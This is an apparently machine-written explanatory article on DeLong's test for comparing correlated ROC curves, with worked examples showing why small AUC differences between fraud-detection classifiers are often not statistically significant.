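# DeLong's Test for Comparing Correlated ROC Curves, and Why Small AUC Differences Between Fraud Classifiers Are Often Not Significant

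## What an AUC is and why two AUCs measured on the same cases are correlated

DeLong's test assesses whether two classifiers that scored the same cases differ in AUC by more than chance in the selection of those cases would produce. AUC is a common measure of how well a classifier's scores separate two classes. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) proposed the method for diagnostic tests in medicine, in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. The mathematics applies equally to fraud models.

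A typical user of DeLong's test is a bank's fraud team with two candidate models. Each model gives every transaction a score, and a higher score means the transaction is more suspicious. The team runs both models on a held-out test set of past transactions whose true labels it knows and that neither model was trained on. Model B's AUC is 0.005 higher than model A's, and the team has to decide whether that is a reason to prefer B.

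### From scores to a curve

To turn scores into decisions, the team picks a threshold and flags every case that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more legitimate cases. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds. Its vertical axis is the share of fraud cases (positives) caught, and its horizontal axis is the share of legitimate cases (negatives) wrongly flagged.

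We can build an ROC curve from the eight invented transactions in the table, which are listed in order of model A's score. Of these, m = 3 are frauds and n = 5 are legitimate. The two middle columns count the transactions the team flags if it sets model A's threshold at the score in that row.

| Transaction | Model A's score | Frauds caught | Legitimate flagged | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
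| Fraud 1 | 0.92 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.88 |
| Legitimate 1 | 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.74 |
| Fraud 2 | 0.71 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.79 |
| Legitimate 2 | 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.41 |
| Fraud 3 | 0.40 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.35 |
| Legitimate 3 | 0.40 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.30 |
| Legitimate 4 | 0.22 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.38 |
| Legitimate 5 | 0.10 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 |

When the threshold is above 0.92, the team flags nothing, and the curve starts in the bottom-left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by a third for each fraud flagged and moves right by a fifth for each legitimate transaction flagged. A fraud and a legitimate transaction both score 0.40, so no threshold can separate them and the curve moves diagonally at that point. It ends in the top-right corner, where the team flags everything. A perfect model's curve would go straight up the left side and then right along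 the top. Scores that carry no information give, on average, the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

### The AUC as a probability over pairs

The AUC is the area under this curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for the diagonal. The areas of the strips under model A's curve add up to 0.767.

There is a second way to reach the same number. Pair every fraud with every legitimate transaction, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. Give model A one point for each pair in which the fraud has the higher score and half a point for a tie. Fraud 1 beats all five legitimate transactions, fraud 2 beats four, and fraud 3 beats two and ties with one. The total is 11.5 points out of 15, again 0.767. In general,

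AUC = P(positive scores higher than negative) + ½ P(the two tie),

for a positive and a negative drawn at random. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this reading to radiologists. They stressed that the equality makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The points total is the statistic U from the Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. So AUC = U/(mn), an equality that Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, credits to Bamber in 1975. Software usually computes U from ranks rather than by looping over the pairs. It ranks all the scores together from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks of the positives and subtracts m(m + 1)/2. Under Model A,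 the frauds have ranks 8, 6 and 3.5, which sum to 17.5, and subtracting 6 leaves 11.5. The 3.5 is the average of the two ranks that the tied transactions occupy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) warns that the equality fails if the program gives tied scores the lower rank instead, which here would reduce the AUC from 0.767 to 0.733. A model that produces only a few distinct scores will have many ties, which makes the error larger.

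The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't account for how rare fraud is or what each kind of mistake costs, which Hanley and McNeil treated as separate matters for the decision-maker. Two ROC curves can cross and still have equal areas under them. A team that can investigate only a few hundred alerts a day works at the far left of the curve, where the better model may have the lower overall AUC.

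### An AUC from a finite test set is an estimate

If the third fraud in the test set had happened to be more blatant and had outscored every legitimate transaction, model A's AUC would have been 14/15, or 0.933, even though the model was the same. Hanley and McNeil therefore distinguished the "true" area, which an infinite sample of cases would give, from the value that a finite sample gives. The team wants to know the true area but has only the value from its test set.

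The standard error measures how far an AUC measured on a test set is likely to be from the true value. It is the standard deviation of the AUC across repeated test sets of the same size drawn from the same stream of transactions. Hanley and McNeil's worked example used 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, which one reader had rated on a five-point scale. The AUC was 0.893 and its standard error was 0.032. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.96. If a method builds 95% intervals correctly, they will contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

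That interval is wide despite the 2,958 pairs in the calculation because the pairs overlap. Each abnormal image appears in 58 of them, so one misleading image can affect many pairs at once. Precision therefore depends on the 109 images rather than the number of pairs, and in a fraud test set it is usually limited by the number of frauds. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud-detection benchmark for AI agents that spend money, has about 30 cases of each type of fraud, and its 95% margin on the share of cases caught is ±0.19. That share describes a point on a curve rather than the area under it, but a small number of cases has a similar effect on the precision of both.

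The null hypothesis is that the two models' true AUCs are equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis holds. By convention, the team declares a difference when p is below 0.05. If the test works properly, its type I error rate, which is how often it declares a difference when none exists, will then be 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and planners often aim for 80% or 90%.

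A p-value above 0.05 is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Hanley and McNeil cautioned that a small study that finds no difference may have missed one. The confidence interval for the difference in AUC is more helpful. According to the MedCalc statistical software handbook page *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a wide interval around zero leaves open the possibility that either test is much better, while a narrow one shows that the two are similar. The page also cautions that with enough cases, a difference of 0.01 can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

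### Shared cases, shared errors

The team's two AUCs are correlated because both models scored the same transactions, which makes this a paired design. Some frauds are hard for almost any model to detect. A thief who uses a stolen card at the victim's usual supermarket, for the usual amount, leaves little sign of fraud in the data. If the test set happens to contain many such cases, both AUCs will be too low.

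In the eight-transaction example, model B scores 12 points out of 15, an AUC of 0.800, which is 0.033 (half a point) higher than model A's. Both models have trouble with fraud 3. Replacing it with the blatant fraud raises model A's AUC by 0.167 and model B's by 0.200, but widens the gap between them by only 0.033. Most of the change from sampling a different fraud is common to both models, so it cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other.

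The variance, which is the square of the standard error, makes this exact:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

A and B are the two estimated AUCs. Their covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when they tend to err in the same direction over repeated test sets. It equals their correlation r times the product of their standard errors. If each AUC has standard error s, the standard error of A − B is s√(2(1 − r)), which shrinks towards zero as r approaches 1. The covariance would be zero if the two models had separate test sets, but it is "typically positive" when they share one (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025, *powerROC*). DeLong's method estimates both variances and the covariance from the shared test set.

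In 1982, Hanley and McNeil published sample-size tables that assumed separate patients for each imaging system, and told readers not to use them for shared cases. Their sequel, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), corrected for the correlation and reported that doing so could raise power considerably. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of this correlation on sample size in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. With a starting AUC of 0.80, raising the correlation between the two tests' results from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the number of participants needed for 80% power by 68% for continuous scores and by 49% for ratings on a discrete scale.

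### Why two overlapping intervals do not settle the comparison

Two AUCs can differ significantly when their confidence intervals overlap, even if they were measured on separate samples. If their standard errors are equal, the 95% intervals overlap until the AUCs differ by 3.92 standard errors, but a difference of 2.77 standard errors is already significant at the 0.05 level. Reports often print each model's AUC with its own interval, and readers may take overlap to mean that the difference is not significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this among common misreadings of intervals.

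Pairing widens the discrepancy. Take AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87, each with a standard error of 0.02. The separate 95% intervals run from 0.811 to 0.889 and from 0.831 to 0.909, so they overlap over most of their length. What follows for the gap of 0.02 depends on a number that neither interval contains:

| Correlation between the AUCs | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
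| 0 | 0.028 | −0.035 to 0.075 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | −0.019 to 0.059 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.002 to 0.038 | 0.03 |

*Machine learning based classification of aggressive and malignant renal tumors* reports DeLong intervals for the AUC differences between many pairs of models. One model had an AUC of 0.86, and two others each had 0.89. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.03 ran from −0.01 to 0.07 for one of the two, and from 0.02 to 0.05 for the other. Both had the same AUC to two decimals, so the second interval is most likely narrower because that model's errors were more strongly correlated with those of the 0.86 model.

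Two confidence intervals that do not overlap imply a significant difference, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. Small differences between good models seldom produce such intervals. For paired data, *Confidence intervals for two sample means* repeats Cumming and Finch's verdict that the separate bars are "irrelevant for inferences about differences" and recommends using the standard error of the paired differences. For AUCs, that means computing a confidence interval for the difference between them.

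### Test cases, training cases and random seeds

So far the two models have stayed fixed while the test cases varied. But different training cases would have produced different models, and a different random seed might have too. The seed is the number that sets a neural network's starting weights or the random choices inside a forest of decision trees.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, used simulation to separate the effect of training cases on AUC from that of test cases. They retrained a logistic regression 1,000 times, each time on a new training sample, and measured its AUC on a small test set (60 cases per class) and a large one (10,000 per class). The AUC varied from one training sample to the next even on the large test set, where almost no test-case noise remained.

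Which source of variance is larger depends on the problem. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, trained neural networks on five tasks and changed one source of randomness at a time. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Their resampling changed training and test cases together, but on the classification tasks the spread was close to what would be expected from the limited size of the test set alone. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite for a language model on a 1,000-item benchmark, where variation between training runs that differed only in their seed was roughly twice the sampling error.

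Changing only the random seed can shift an AUC enough to matter to the fraud team. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, found that the AUC of random forests had a median standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds. A new seed reversed which algorithm looked better 10.4% of the time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured the AUCs of small classifiers in 1,120 experimental settings and found a median standard deviation of 0.0081 across seeds and 0.0071 across redrawn data. Both standard deviations in the second study are larger than model B's lead of 0.005.

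DeLong's test accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test cases. Its null hypothesis, as Chen and colleagues explain, is that two trained and frozen models have equal true AUCs. The test therefore suits a team about to deploy one of two finished models, but not a team that retrains every month or a researcher who claims that one algorithm beats another. Even a statistically significant difference can change sign with the next training run.

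## How DeLong's test works

To judge whether model B's lead of 0.005 is significant, the fraud team needs the standard error of the difference, which depends on the covariance of the two AUCs. One test set gives only one AUC per model, so the team cannot observe this covariance directly. Hanley and McNeil's 1983 method took the correlation between the AUCs from a printed table. DeLong and colleagues estimated the covariance from the test cases, without assuming a distribution for the scores. Their method splits each AUC into contributions from individual cases and measures how much those contributions vary.

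### Placement values

An invented test set of four frauds and five legitimate transactions (m = 4, n = 5) is small enough to work through by hand.

| Transaction | Score, model A | Score, model B | Placement value, A | Placement value, B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud 1 | 9 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fraud 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Fraud 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
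| Fraud 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Legitimate 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Legitimate 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Legitimate 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Legitimate 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Legitimate 5 | 8 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

A fraud's placement value is the share of legitimate transactions that it outranks. Fraud 3 scores 6 under model A, which is higher than the legitimate scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1 but not 8, so its value is 4/5. A legitimate transaction's placement value is the share of frauds that outrank it. Legitimate 5 scores 8 under model A, and only fraud 1 scores higher, so its value is 1/4. In both classes, a high value means that the model ranks the case correctly against most cases in the other class.

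The manual page for Stata's *roctab*, a command in a statistics package, gives the formulas in full. Write X for a fraud's score, Y for a legitimate transaction's score, and ψ(X, Y) for the points from one pair: 1 if X is higher, ½ for a tie, 0 if X is lower. Then

V10(Xi) = (1/n) Σj ψ(Xi, Yj) for fraud i,

V01(Yj) = (1/m) Σi ψ(Xi, Yj) for legitimate transaction j.

The average placement value in either class equals the AUC. Under model A, the four frauds' values sum to 3.0, which gives an average of 3.0/4 = 0.75. The five legitimate transactions' values sum to 3.75, which gives 3.75/5 = 0.75. Model B's AUC is 0.70 when calculated from either class.

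A placement value also shows how much one case affects the AUC. If the team deleted fraud 4, the worst-ranked fraud, model A's AUC would rise from 0.75 to 0.87. Deleting fraud 2, whose value of 0.80 is close to the average, would lower it only to 0.73. The jackknife, a general method for finding standard errors, also recomputes an estimate with one case left out at a time. According to Cleveland Clinic's *roc masterpiece*, an old program for the SAS statistics package, DeLong's method is closely related to the jackknife.

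### From placement values to a p-value

Each fraud has one placement value per model, so the four frauds supply four pairs of numbers. S10 is the ordinary sample covariance matrix of those pairs. Its entry for models r and s is

S10(r, s) = 1/(m − 1) × Σi [V10 of fraud i under r − AUC of r] × [V10 of fraud i under s − AUC of s].

S01 is the same matrix for the legitimate transactions, with n − 1 in place of m − 1. The estimated covariance matrix of the AUCs is then

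S = S10/m + S01/n.

The formula divides by m and n because each AUC is an average, and the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of cases in it.

For model A, the frauds' placement values differ from 0.75 by 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.35. The squares of these deviations sum to 0.19, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 0.0633. Model B's deviations from 0.70 are 0.30, 0.30, −0.30 and −0.30, so its variance is 0.36/3 = 0.12. The products of the two models' deviations for each fraud sum to 0.18, so the covariance is 0.18/3 = 0.06. The next column shows the results of the same steps for the legitimate transactions.

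| | Frauds (S10) | Legitimate (S01) | S10/4 + S01/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, model A | 0.0633 | 0.0938 | 0.0346 |
| Variance, model B | 0.1200 | 0.0750 | 0.0450 |
| Covariance | 0.0600 | 0.0313 | 0.0213 |

The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The frauds contribute (0.0633 + 0.1200 − 0.1200)/4 = 0.0158, and the legitimate transactions contribute (0.0938 + 0.0750 − 0.0625)/5 = 0.0213. The total is 0.0371, so the standard error is √0.0371 = 0.193.

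The test statistic is the gap divided by its standard error:

z = (0.75 − 0.70)/0.193 = 0.26.

If the true AUCs are equal, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution. The probability of a value at least 0.26 from zero in either direction is then about 0.80, which is the p-value. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.33 to 0.43, so nine transactions provide almost no evidence about which model is better.

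The last column of the first table gives a shortcut. The variance of its entries for the frauds, divided by 4, is 0.0158, and the variance of its entries for the legitimate transactions, divided by 5, is 0.0213. The test therefore depends only on the case-by-case differences between the models' placement values, so errors common to both models cancel.

The split by class also shows which cases limit precision. Suppose the team had 5,000 legitimate transactions instead of five, with the same spread of placement values. Their contribution to the variance would fall from 0.0213 to 0.00002, while the frauds' contribution would stay at 0.0158.

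The two columns of scores have to line up case by case. If a data-handling error reversed the order of model B's scores for the four frauds, both AUCs would stay the same, but the standard error of the gap between them would rise from 0.193 to 0.312. Software may not detect the error. *Compare two ROC curves*, a help page for the R package pROC, says the program treats two curves as paired if their lists of true labels are identical, and reordering scores among the frauds leaves those lists unchanged.

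The same formula gives a standard error for a single AUC. For the 109 CT images in Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper, Stata reports a standard error of 0.0307 by DeLong's method and 0.0320 by Hanley and McNeil's. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues proved in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics* (2025) that DeLong's interval for a single AUC is identical to an earlier one by the statistician Pranab Sen. Other researchers had compared the two as if they were different methods.

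### Why the statistic is approximately normal

The central limit theorem states that an average of many independent quantities is approximately normal. An AUC is an average over mn pairs, but the theorem does not apply directly because the pairs share cases and so are not independent. Wassily Hoeffding solved this problem in 1948 for a broad class of estimates called U-statistics. A U-statistic is the average of one function over all possible small groups of observations. For the AUC, each group is one fraudulent and one legitimate transaction, and the function is ψ. As Grolleau and colleagues recount, Hoeffding showed that as the sample grows, these estimates converge to the true value and their distribution approaches the normal.

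The proof separates the error in an AUC into parts:

estimated AUC − true AUC = average over positives + average over negatives + remainder.

Each positive contributes to the first average its placement value against the whole population of negatives, minus the true AUC. Each of these quantities depends on only one case, so they are independent and the central limit theorem applies to their average. The same holds for the negatives. The remainder depends on how particular cases are paired. Its variance shrinks like 1/(mn), while the variances of the two averages shrink like 1/m and 1/n. With m = 100 frauds and n = 10,000 legitimate transactions, 1/(mn) is one millionth, and the remainder hardly matters. A difference between two AUCs has the same structure, because it is the average of ψ for model A minus ψ for model B over the same pairs.

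Real test sets contain only a sample of each class, so DeLong's method has to compute placement values against that sample instead of the population. This makes the variance estimate slightly too large on average, because pairing noise enters both S10 and S01 and the formula counts the remainder's variance twice. Chen and colleagues compared DeLong's estimate with an unbiased one in 20,000 simulated test sets per setting and judged the difference too small to matter in practice. With fixed models and fresh test data, the type I error rate was close to the intended 5%.

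### Three or more models

DeLong's test can compare several models at once. With K models, S10 and S01 become K × K matrices, and the formula for S does not change. The null hypothesis is that all K true AUCs are equal.

The team writes the comparisons as the rows of a contrast matrix L, in which each row's weights sum to zero. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a chapter of that package's manual, gives an example with three models, the second of which is the reference. The row (1, −1, 0) subtracts the reference's AUC from the first model's, and the row (0, −1, 1) subtracts it from the third's. If θ is the column of estimated AUCs and a prime turns rows into columns, the statistic is

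Q = (Lθ)′ (L S L′)⁻¹ (Lθ).

Q measures the size of all the gaps together, relative to their standard errors and correlations. Under the null hypothesis, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of linearly independent rows, which is two here. Four models make six pairs, but three of the gaps determine the other three, so a test of all six has three degrees of freedom. The choice of reference model does not affect Q. With only two models, Q is z squared, which is 0.067 in the nine-transaction example, and the p-value is the same as for the z test.

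Other contrasts test narrower hypotheses. Stata's *roccomp* command for comparing AUCs accepts the rows (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which compare the first model with the third and the second with the fourth. A fraud team could use them to test whether a new data source improves either of two algorithms.

The example in the 1988 paper compares three indices meant to predict which of 49 patients with ovarian cancer and an obstructed intestine would benefit from surgery. The indices are the K-G score and two measures of nutritional status, albumin and total protein. A worked example in SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* repeats the comparison on the 43 patients with complete records, with 12 in one outcome group and 31 in the other.

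| Index | AUC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 0.737 | 0.093 | 0.555 to 0.918 |
| K-G score | 0.726 | 0.103 | 0.524 to 0.927 |
| Total protein | 0.648 | 0.100 | 0.452 to 0.844 |

The joint test gives Q = 2.53 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.28), so the data do not show that the indices differ. SAS also tests each nutritional measure against the K-G score. The remaining comparison, albumin against total protein, comes from applying DeLong's formula to the patient data in the manual.

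| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin − K-G score | 0.011 | 0.095 | 0.91 |
| Total protein − K-G score | −0.078 | 0.105 | 0.46 |
| Albumin − total protein | 0.089 | 0.056 | 0.11 |

The gaps of 0.078 and 0.089 are similar, but the larger one has only about half the standard error of the smaller. This is because albumin and total protein tend to rank the same patients high or low, so their AUCs have a correlation of about 0.8, while each has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the AUC of the K-G score. Still, none of the gaps is significant. With 12 patients in the smaller group, a gap of almost 0.09 could arise by chance.

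These figures differ somewhat from those in the 1988 paper because of missing data. Six of the 49 patients lack a total protein measurement, and five of those also lack albumin. Cleveland Clinic's program, which contains all 49 records, drops incomplete patients from each pairwise comparison before it computes placement values. The original analysis computed placement values first and dropped patients afterwards. This choice can change an AUC by more than a small gap between models. The K-G score's AUC, for example, is 0.726 for the 43 complete patients but 0.687 for all 49. A fraud team faces the same decision when one of its models cannot score some transactions.

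### Computing placement values from ranks

Computing placement values directly from their definition requires comparing every fraud with every legitimate transaction. This takes 50 million comparisons per model for a test set with 500 frauds and 100,000 legitimate transactions, and 10 billion for one with 100,000 of each.

Sun and Xu (2015), in *ROC Analysis Tool Based on DeLong's Method*, offer software for the comparison and cite the faster algorithm they had published the year before. It uses midranks, in which tied scores share their average rank. The program ranks each model's scores three times: once with all the cases together, once among the positives alone and once among the negatives alone. A positive's rank among all cases counts the cases of both classes at or below it, and its rank among positives counts only the positives. Subtracting leaves the number of negatives that it outranks,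 with ties counting one half:

V10 = (rank among all cases − rank among positives)/n,

V01 = 1 − (rank among all cases − rank among negatives)/m.

In the nine-transaction example, the scores under each model are the numbers 1 to 9, so each score equals its overall rank. Fraud 3 has rank 6 overall under model A and rank 2 among the frauds, so its placement value is (6 − 2)/5 = 0.80. Legitimate 5 has rank 8 overall and rank 5 among the legitimate transactions, so its placement value is 1 − (8 − 5)/4 = 0.25, and both values match the table.

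Sorting takes up most of the running time, and the number of steps to sort N scores grows in proportion to N log N. For 500 frauds and 100,000 legitimate transactions, N log₂ N is about 1.7 million, roughly a thirtieth of the number of pairs. With 100,000 cases in each class, it is about 3.5 million, compared with 10 billion pairs. The saving is smaller when frauds are rare. The result is exactly the same as from the direct calculation.

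The rank formula was in use before 2014. Cleveland Clinic's program, written for versions 5 and 6 of SAS, computed placement values by subtracting one set of tied ranks from another. pROC now uses Sun and Xu's version for paired curves, and the Python toolbox WORC includes code for it. Grolleau and colleagues chose it for their sample-size calculator, which has to repeat DeLong's test on many simulated data sets while the user waits. Xu and other colleagues later published a version that is both fast and unbiased (Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linearithmic and unbiased implementation of DeLong's algorithm*).

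### Outcomes with more than two values

An AUC requires a yes-or-no outcome, but a bank may care about the amount lost in each case. The bank could count every loss above some limit as a positive, but this would treat a loss just over the limit the same as a ruinous one. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2026) extended DeLong's test to any outcome whose values have an order.

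Two measures, the C index and the coefficient of monotone association, reduce to the AUC when the outcome is binary. The C index is the share of pairs with different outcomes in which the case with the higher outcome also has the higher score, counting tied scores as one half. The coefficient of monotone association also weights each pair by the difference in rank between its outcomes. Ranking a trivial loss above a huge one therefore lowers the coefficient more than misordering two similar losses. For continuous scores and outcomes, the two measures are rescaled versions of Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, the standard rank correlations.

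Walz and colleagues proved that the estimates for several models on shared cases are jointly normal in large samples, so the z and chi-square tests take the same form as before. The calculation still needs only about N log N steps for each model. In simulations with 100,000 repetitions and two equally good predictors, the test for Spearman's rho gave p-values with the correct distribution even with 50 cases.

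For a binary outcome, their test matches DeLong's except that it divides by m and n instead of m − 1 and n − 1. In the nine-transaction example, this lowers the variance of the AUC gap from 0.0371 to 0.0289. With 500 frauds, it lowers the frauds' contribution to the variance by only 0.2%.

### What the test assumes

The formula gives a valid p-value only under certain conditions:

- The cases are independent of one another. If one stolen card produces twenty fraudulent payments, the formula treats them as twenty separate pieces of evidence, and the standard error is usually too small.

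- Both models are fixed before the test. In one simulation by Kampf and colleagues, with 800 training cases and 100 predictors, nominal 95% intervals contained the fitted model's true AUC 95% of the time, but contained the AUC of an ideally trained model only 68% of the time.

- The test data are separate from the training data. A model scores its own training cases too well, and the formula makes no allowance for that. Chen and colleagues called testing on the training set a misuse of the method.

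- Both classes contain enough cases for the normal approximation to hold. With ten cases per class and a true AUC of about 0.92, DeLong's 95% interval for a single AUC contained the true value in only 79% of Kampf and colleagues' simulations.

- The variance of the difference does not vanish. If both models put the cases in the same order, every difference in placement values is zero, and z is zero divided by zero.

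The last condition can also fail in less obvious ways. If both models separate the test cases perfectly, both AUCs are 1 and all the estimated variances are zero. pROC then returns a p-value of 1 and warns that this is misleading, since another test set might well reveal a difference. The condition can also fail for nested models, where one model uses all the predictors of the other plus extra ones. If the extra predictors are worthless, the two models converge as the training data grow, and the difference between their AUCs shrinks along with its standard error. SAS cautions that the test is not valid in this case and will tend to miss differences.

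The formula also treats the numbers of positives and negatives as fixed, but a team that tests on all of last month's transactions did not choose how many would be fraudulent. Kampf and colleagues derived intervals for a single AUC that allow these numbers to vary, and in large test sets their intervals were almost the same as DeLong's.

### Equal areas do not mean equal curves

DeLong's null hypothesis is only that the two AUCs are equal, so the test can miss a large difference between two curves that cross. Suppose model C scores half of all frauds above every legitimate transaction and spreads the other half evenly among the legitimate transactions. Model D scores every fraud above 75% of legitimate transactions and below the other 25%. Model C's AUC is the average of 1 for the first half of frauds and 0.5 for the second, which is 0.75, the same as model D's.

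| Share of legitimate transactions flagged | Frauds caught, model C | Frauds caught, model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 55% | 0% |
| 30% | 65% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

The curves cross where the team flags 25% of legitimate transactions. A bank that can investigate only 1% of them should choose model C, since model D would catch no fraud at that rate. DeLong's test cannot detect this difference, however large the test set, because its null hypothesis, that the AUCs are equal, is true. It would give a significant result about 5% of the time, as it does for two models with identical curves.

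Other tests compare the curves more directly. In 1996, Venkatraman and Begg published a test of the null hypothesis that the two curves are the same everywhere. pROC includes this test and finds the p-value by repeatedly permuting the ranks of the cases. With enough data, the test would detect the difference between models C and D, but it would not show which one the bank should use.

For that, the bank can fix the share of legitimate transactions it is willing to flag and compare how much of the fraud each classifier catches at that share. It can also compare partial AUCs, the areas under one stretch of each curve. pROC uses the bootstrap for both comparisons. It redraws the test cases at random with replacement, 2,000 times by default, and estimates the standard error from the spread of the recomputed differences. For data with few positives, its help page recommends keeping the number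 of cases in each class the same in every redraw, since a redraw might otherwise contain no fraud.

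## How many frauds it takes to detect a small AUC difference

DeLong's test gives the fraud team a standard error once both models have scored the test set, but the team needs to know beforehand whether it could detect an AUC lead of 0.005 with that set. This depends heavily on the number of frauds in the set and hardly at all on the number of legitimate transactions.

### Why more legitimate transactions add so little

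Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the variance of a single AUC that needs only the AUC itself and the two class sizes:

Var(AUC) = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (mn).

A is the true AUC. Q1 is the probability that two random frauds both outrank the same random legitimate transaction, and Q2 is the probability that one random fraud outranks two random legitimate transactions.

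The three terms come from the overlap between pairs. Each pair has variance A(1 − A). It shares its legitimate transaction with m − 1 other pairs, and its covariance with each is Q1 − A². It shares its fraud with n − 1 other pairs, and its covariance with each is Q2 − A². Pairs with no transaction in common have zero covariance.

To let researchers plan a study before they have data, Hanley and McNeil assumed that the scores in each class follow a negative exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones. Under this assumption, Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A).

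When legitimate transactions vastly outnumber frauds, the last term dominates the sum and n cancels:

Var(AUC) ≈ (Q2 − A²)/m = [A²(1 − A)/(1 + A)]/m.

The constant that is divided by m is the variance of the frauds' placement values, which DeLong's method estimates from the data as S10. It is 0.0804 at an AUC of 0.75 and 0.0231 at 0.95. The legitimate transactions' contribution to the variance of the AUC estimate, S01/n, is almost zero.

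The table shows the standard error for a test set with 98 frauds as the number of legitimate transactions grows.

| Legitimate transactions | Standard error at AUC 0.75 | Standard error at AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.0348 | 0.0162 |
| 980 | 0.0293 | 0.0154 |
| 9,800 | 0.0287 | 0.0154 |
| 56,863 | 0.0286 | 0.0154 |

At an AUC of 0.95, multiplying the number of legitimate transactions by 580 lowers the standard error by only 5%. Doubling the number of frauds from 98 to 196 would lower it by 29%, to 0.0109. A team that needs to save computing time can therefore keep every fraud and a random sample of about ten legitimate transactions per fraud. Because the sample is random, the expected AUC doesn't change.

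### The European credit-card data

Many fraud-detection papers use *creditcard*, a dataset of European card payments that Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) published on OpenML. It covers two days in September 2013 and contains 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions. Holding out 20% for testing, a common choice, leaves about 98 frauds in the test set.

At an AUC of 0.95, the standard error of each model's AUC is then about 0.0154. If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.0154 × √(2 × 0.2) = 0.0097. The difference must exceed 1.96 times that, or 0.019, to be significant at the 0.05 level, so a difference of 0.005 is far too small.

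A single fraud can produce a lead of that size. If model B ranks one of the 98 frauds above half of the legitimate transactions and model A ranks it below all of them, that fraud alone puts model B ahead by 0.5/98, or about 0.005. The bank would miss the fraud with either model, since it investigates only the highest scores.

Suppose instead that model B's true AUC is 0.005 higher than model A's. The test would detect this difference only about 8% of the time. A significant result would also overstate the difference, because the observed gap would have to be almost four times the true one to reach significance. About one significant result in twelve would favour model A, the worse model.

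For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of samples land beyond it. (If the true gap were exactly at the threshold, about half of the samples would fall short.) Solving for the number of frauds gives

m = 2(1 − r) × (Q2 − A²) × (2.80/gap)².

With r = 0.8, an AUC of 0.95 and a gap of 0.005, m is about 2,900. That is six times the number of frauds in the whole European dataset, including training cases. At the dataset's rate of 246 frauds per day, a large card processor would accumulate 2,900 in about 12 days, plus the time customers take to report them.

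### The smallest gap a test set can detect

The next table applies the same formula to other test sets. Each entry is the smallest true gap that DeLong's test would detect with 80% power, if legitimate transactions are plentiful and both AUCs have the same standard error.

| Frauds | AUC 0.75, r = 0.5 | AUC 0.75, r = 0.8 | AUC 0.75, r = 0.95 | AUC 0.95, r = 0.5 | AUC 0.95, r = 0.8 | AUC 0.95, r = 0.95 |
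|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.112 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
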